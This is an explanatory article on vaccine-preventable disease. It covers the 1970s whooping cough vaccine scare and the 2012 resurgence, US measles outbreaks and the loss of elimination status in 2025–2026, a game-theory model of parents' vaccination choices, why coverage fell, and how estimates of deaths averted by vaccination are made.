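Japan recorded only 393 cases and no deaths in 1974. Its ratio of deaths to cases in 1979 was almost nine times Britain's, perhaps because Japanese doctors reported fewer of the mild cases.

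England and Wales had about 100,000 reported pertussis cases a year before the vaccine arrived in 1957, according to *Investigating the pertussis resurgence in England and Wales*. The whole British epidemic of the late 1970s produced about as many cases as one ordinary year before vaccination. That is fewer than we would expect if nobody had ever been vaccinated, which is consistent with most older children still having some protection.

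Factors other than falling vaccination may have contributed to the rise. Whooping cough peaks every three or four years even where coverage is high, so some increase was due anyway. Publicity probably increased reporting too, although it is hard to see how this could explain Japan's rise from no deaths to 41. The later recovery also counts against these explanations. *Pertussis immunisation and control in England and Wales, 1957 to 2012* (Amirthalingam, Gupta and Campbell, 2013) describes how incidence fell during a long period of high coverage after the scare.

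Comparisons between countries show the same pattern. *Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (1998) found that whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in Hungary, Poland, East Germany and the United States, which kept coverage high, than in eight countries where opposition had disrupted vaccination. Countries count whooping cough differently, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but only enormous differences in reporting could explain a hundredfold gap.

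The best evidence that vaccines prevent whooping cough comes from randomised trials, some of which were possible only because a country had stopped vaccinating. Sweden gave up its old vaccine in 1979, so researchers there could later compare new vaccines with no vaccine. A vaccine tested in Göteborg in the early 1990s prevented 71% of cases, according to *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*, and two tested in Italy each prevented 84%.

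A rise in whooping cough cases does not always mean that vaccination has fallen. England and Wales had another resurgence around 2012 despite high coverage. The countries with a clear resurgence then had all switched six to nine years earlier to acellular vaccines, which contain only purified parts of the bacterium and protect for less time. Reported cases worldwide reached 941,565 in 2024, more than five times the usual number before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Routine DTP Vaccination Coverage and Herd Immunity Against Pertussis in 2024*. Vaccination had not fully recovered, but whooping cough had also been unusually rare during the pandemic, which probably left more people without recent immunity.

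### Measles in 2025 and 2026

Measles is returning to the United States after a much smaller fall in vaccination. Two doses of the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine prevent 97% of measles cases, according to the CDC. Coverage among children starting kindergarten, at about age five, fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26.

| United States | 2025 | 2026, to 3 December |
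|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 2,289 | 6,943 |
| Deaths counted by the CDC | 3 | 12 |
| MMR coverage, school year ending that year | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine | 3.6% | 4.2% |

The US measles total for 2026 is the highest since 1991, and 775 patients had gone to hospital by early December (Xinhua, *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026*, 2026). Almost two-thirds of the cases occurred after 6 August. The true numbers are higher. State health departments have counted at least 15 deaths, nine of them in Pennsylvania, but officials are still agreeing on a standard definition of a measles death (Parkinson, *Measles Update*, 2026). Some cases are never counted. In Gaines County, Texas, the centre of a large outbreak in 2025, officials confirmed 414 cases but lacked the information to confirm another 182 probable cases among minors in March alone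 (PBS News, *There are already more U.S. measles cases this year*).

About 97% of the 2026 patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. The CDC combines the two groups, so the share known to be unvaccinated is lower. Even so, outbreaks appear to be concentrated in communities with low coverage. If 92% of Americans had received a vaccine that is 97% effective, everyone else was susceptible, and the whole population was equally exposed, vaccinated people would make up about a quarter of the cases.

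A fall of three percentage points can matter because measles spreads so easily. An infected person would infect about 12 to 18 others if nobody were immune. In a community where people of all ages were vaccinated at the kindergarten rate and immunity came only from the vaccine, even the lower figure of 12 would give an R of 0.92 with 2019–20 coverage and 1.24 with 2025–26 coverage, so an outbreak that would once have died out could now grow. The change is smaller for the country as a whole, since most adults grew up when coverage was higher or had measles as children.

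National coverage cannot explain the timing, however. It barely changed between the last two school years, while cases tripled. The country also had 1,274 cases in 2019, when coverage was still above 95%, and only 59 in 2023. Low local coverage makes large outbreaks possible, but whether one occurs also depends on whether travellers bring in the virus and whom they meet.

On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000. A country loses the status when the same strain has spread continuously for at least 12 months, and can regain it only after at least 12 months without such spread. Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs on the same day, according to a Contagion Live article, *It's official*. Canada had lost its status a year earlier, which meant that the Americas as a whole lost theirs too (PAHO, 2025).

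PAHO (2026) counted 15,152 confirmed cases and 29 deaths across the region in 2025. A later PAHO report lists 48,690 cases and 51 deaths in 2026 by 8 August, including 31,140 cases in Guatemala.

None of this shows what measles would do without a vaccine. The CDC estimates that before vaccination, when the US population was smaller, measles put 48,000 Americans in hospital and killed 400 to 500 every year. The 2026 death toll is about 3% of the annual toll before vaccination.

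### The vaccination game

People often attribute falling vaccination to the success of vaccines. *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)* argues that when people cannot see the illnesses and deaths that vaccines prevent, "they may see only risks, often exaggerated or invented". This explanation applies the preparedness paradox to a routine measure.

The mathematicians Chris Bauch and David Earn studied a related idea in *Vaccination and the theory of games* (2004). In their model, parents choose whatever they think is safer for their own child. Let *r* be the perceived risk of harm from the vaccine divided by the perceived risk of harm from catching the disease. Let *π*(*p*) be the chance that an unvaccinated child will eventually catch the disease when a share *p* of children are vaccinated. Parents vaccinate if

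*r* < *π*(*p*).

As more parents vaccinate, the disease becomes rarer and *π*(*p*) falls, so vaccination becomes less attractive to the next family. Uptake settles where the two sides are equal. For a vaccine that gives complete, lifelong protection, this happens at

*p* = 1 − 1 ÷ [*R*₀(1 − *r*)],

where *R*₀ is the value of R when nobody is immune. If *r* is at least 1 − 1/*R*₀, nobody vaccinates. Stopping the disease from spreading altogether takes coverage of 1 − 1/*R*₀. Uptake always settles below this if parents see any risk at all in the vaccine, because once the disease has disappeared even a tiny risk is greater than none.

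The table applies the formula to a disease like measles, with an *R*₀ of 15. Stopping its spread would take coverage of 93.3%.

| Perceived risk of vaccine relative to disease (*r*) | Uptake |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Just under 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% |
| 0.8 | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% |
| 0.94 | 0% |

Success alone therefore has little effect in this model. If parents judge the risks accurately and the vaccine is a thousand times safer than the disease, uptake stops less than a percentage point below the target. For uptake to fall below 87%, parents must think the vaccine is at least half as dangerous as the disease. They could think this because they have forgotten how serious the disease is, because a scare has exaggerated the vaccine's danger, or both.

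The parents in the game also know that other people's vaccinations protect their child, and they take advantage of it, so they are not making the mistake that defines the preparedness paradox. A parent who instead believes that measles was never dangerous underestimates its harm, which raises *r*.

Unlike the parents in the model, real parents don't calculate the odds of infection, and many want to protect other people's children. The model also leaves out vaccination requirements, which most American schools have. It assumes that everyone mixes evenly, but unvaccinated families often live near each other. The model is more useful for showing which beliefs could cause a collapse in vaccination than for predicting coverage in a particular country.

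Britain's whooping cough scare fits the model's account of a sudden rise in *r*. The old vaccine did have unpleasant side effects. In later trials, 11.5% of infants who received a vaccine of that type cried for three hours or more, compared with 1.9% of those who received one of the purified vaccines. Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* calls the parents' worry reasonable, although those who thought refusing the vaccine would protect their children were wrong.

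*The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* argues that the scare revived a suspicion of vaccines dating back to the compulsory vaccination laws of the 19th century. It rejects the view that opposition was simply a new development caused by unfamiliarity with childhood diseases. People also opposed vaccines when those diseases were still common, which is good evidence that the success of vaccination doesn't fully explain the opposition, though it may have made the old suspicion easier to revive.

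### Why childhood vaccination has fallen

The rarity of measles does not appear to be the main reason for the recent decline in American vaccination coverage. If it were, coverage should have fallen steadily after 2000, when the disease was eliminated in the United States. Coverage was still 95.2% in 2019–20, after almost two decades in which few parents had seen a case. The decline began with the COVID-19 pandemic, and the pandemic did not make parents suddenly less familiar with measles.

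The return of measles has not so far reversed the decline in vaccination. Exemptions rose in 41 states in 2025–26, according to the CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026). Parents enrolled these kindergartners during or soon after the worst year for measles in more than three decades. Coverage may take longer to respond, because children usually receive their first MMR dose at about one year old.

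Distrust, especially of compulsory vaccination, fits the timing better. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of American adults said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks, the same share as in 2019. But support for requiring vaccination in public schools had fallen from 82% to 70%, with most of the change among Republicans. The survey covered all adults, however, and the small minority who refuse vaccines may think differently.

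Exemptions also point towards deliberate refusal. Medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20, so the whole increase is in religious or personal exemptions, according to *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, 2026). But an exemption form does not show whether a parent fears the vaccine, dismisses the disease, objects to being told what to do or finds the form easier than a visit to the doctor.

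Refusal cannot account for every missing vaccination record. In 2025–26, about 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing the MMR doses, while about 155,000 had an exemption from at least one vaccine. That leaves about 125,000 or more with neither a complete MMR record nor an exemption. Some may have had trouble getting to a clinic, others may have been vaccinated but lacked the paperwork, and some schools may not have enforced the rules. The CDC's totals do not separate these groups.

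Policy matters too, but its recent effect is hard to measure. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that the latest fall coincided with the Trump administration's changes to vaccine policy. Those changes may have added to the decline but cannot have started it, because it was already under way when the administration took office in 2025. Texas made school exemptions easier to obtain in 2025, when it had more than half of the country's measles cases, according to Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record*. Its legislators almost certainly knew about the disease when they made the change.

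Distrust of requirements therefore seems the best explanation for the rise in American exemptions. Poor access and weak enforcement probably explain a substantial share of the other missed vaccinations, and both problems may be worse when parents see little risk from the diseases. This judgement is based mostly on timing, and a study that followed individual families could change it. The causes can also differ in other countries, especially poorer ones where the pandemic interrupted vaccination services.

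### The estimate of 154 million deaths averted

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, a study the World Health Organization funded, estimated that vaccination against 14 diseases averted 154 million deaths between June 1974 and May 2024. Measles vaccine accounted for 93.7 million of them, or 60.8%, followed by tetanus vaccine with 27.9 million and whooping cough vaccine with 13.2 million. About 95% of the people saved were children under five.

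In the counterfactual, nobody received these vaccines after 1974, but nutrition and medical care still improved, so a smaller share of infected children would have died in later years. Suppose a vaccine prevents a million infections a year. If 3% of infected children would have died in 1974 but only 1% in 2024, the vaccine averts 30,000 deaths in 1974 and 10,000 in 2024. Applying the 1974 death rate to every year would attribute to vaccines lives that better nutrition and care would have saved.

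The researchers allowed for this in different ways for different diseases. For tetanus, whooping cough, diphtheria and tuberculosis, they started from estimates of the deaths in each country and used vaccine coverage and effectiveness to calculate how many there would have been without vaccination. Because those deaths reflect the care available at the time, the estimates without vaccination do too. For measles, they simulated the spread of the virus with two existing models and accounted for the falling risk of death among infected people. They attributed 40% of the fall in infant mortality since 1974 to vaccines.

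This baseline assumes that care would have improved in the same way without vaccines. Hospitals full of measles patients might have treated other children less well, or governments might have spent the vaccine money on clinics and food. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger.

The share of people who would have been infected without vaccination is much easier to estimate for measles than for COVID-19, because almost every child caught measles before the vaccine. The share of infected children who would have died is less certain, especially in countries that did not register most deaths. If the true fatality rate were a third lower than the rate used in the models, measles vaccine would have averted about 62 million deaths and the total would be about 123 million.

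The researchers call their estimate a conservative minimum, partly because it leaves out smallpox, influenza and COVID-19 vaccines. Leaving these out makes it conservative as a total for all vaccines, but the estimate for the 14 diseases could still be too high. The researchers also lacked coverage data for many countries before 1980 and had to fill the gaps. They warn that they chose the widths of their models' intervals in advance and that these intervals are not limits on the final result, so the 154 million has no reliable margin of error.

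### What the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium has learned

Some of the models behind the 154 million estimate came from the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, a network of research groups that has estimated the effects of vaccines in poorer countries since 2016. For most diseases, the consortium uses at least two models built by different groups. Each group runs its model with 200 sets of plausible values, using the same sets with and without vaccination. The consortium gives each model of a disease equal weight.

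The consortium's first two main estimates look very different.

| | Li and colleagues | Toor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 98 | 112 |
| Deaths counted | Those averted from 2000 to 2030 | Those averted at any time by vaccinations given from 2000 to 2030 |
| Deaths averted | 69 million | 97 million |
| 95% interval | 52 to 88 million | 80 to 120 million |

The first estimate comes from *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* (Li, Mukandavire and colleagues, 2021), and the second from *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* (Toor, Echeverria-Londono and colleagues, 2021). If a baby vaccinated against hepatitis B in 2020 avoids dying of liver disease in 2070, only the second estimate counts that death as averted. *Estimating the impact of vaccination* (Gaythorpe, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the consortium counted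 the deaths averted between 2000 and 2016 in the same way for both studies, the results were 29.4 million and 30.2 million. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the studies counted.

The studies also used different counterfactuals. Li and colleagues assumed that vaccination stopped in 2000, so many people would still have been immune from earlier vaccination. Toor and colleagues assumed no vaccination from 1980 onward, apart from some emergency yellow fever campaigns, so more people would have gained immunity by surviving the disease. The close agreement for 2000 to 2016 suggests that the choice of counterfactual made little difference to the total, although other changes between the studies could have hidden its effect.

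Using several models captures more of the uncertainty than running one model many times. The interval around the 69 million estimate extends about 25% either side, compared with 3% for the best-known global estimate for COVID-19 vaccines. But Li and colleagues assumed that errors in different models were independent, so their interval, like the COVID-19 one, leaves out shared errors, such as mistakes in the population and coverage figures that every group used.

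Gaythorpe and colleagues write that modellers lack some of the data they need even for the best-studied diseases, and that uncertainty is still hard to explain to the people who use the estimates. Each update can change the results, and people can lose trust in them if the differences aren't explained. The consortium therefore records the data and code behind every report so that others can trace why a number changed. The groups ran the models for their first results in 2017, with coverage data up to 2016, but published them in 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted the vaccination programmes they were forecasting.
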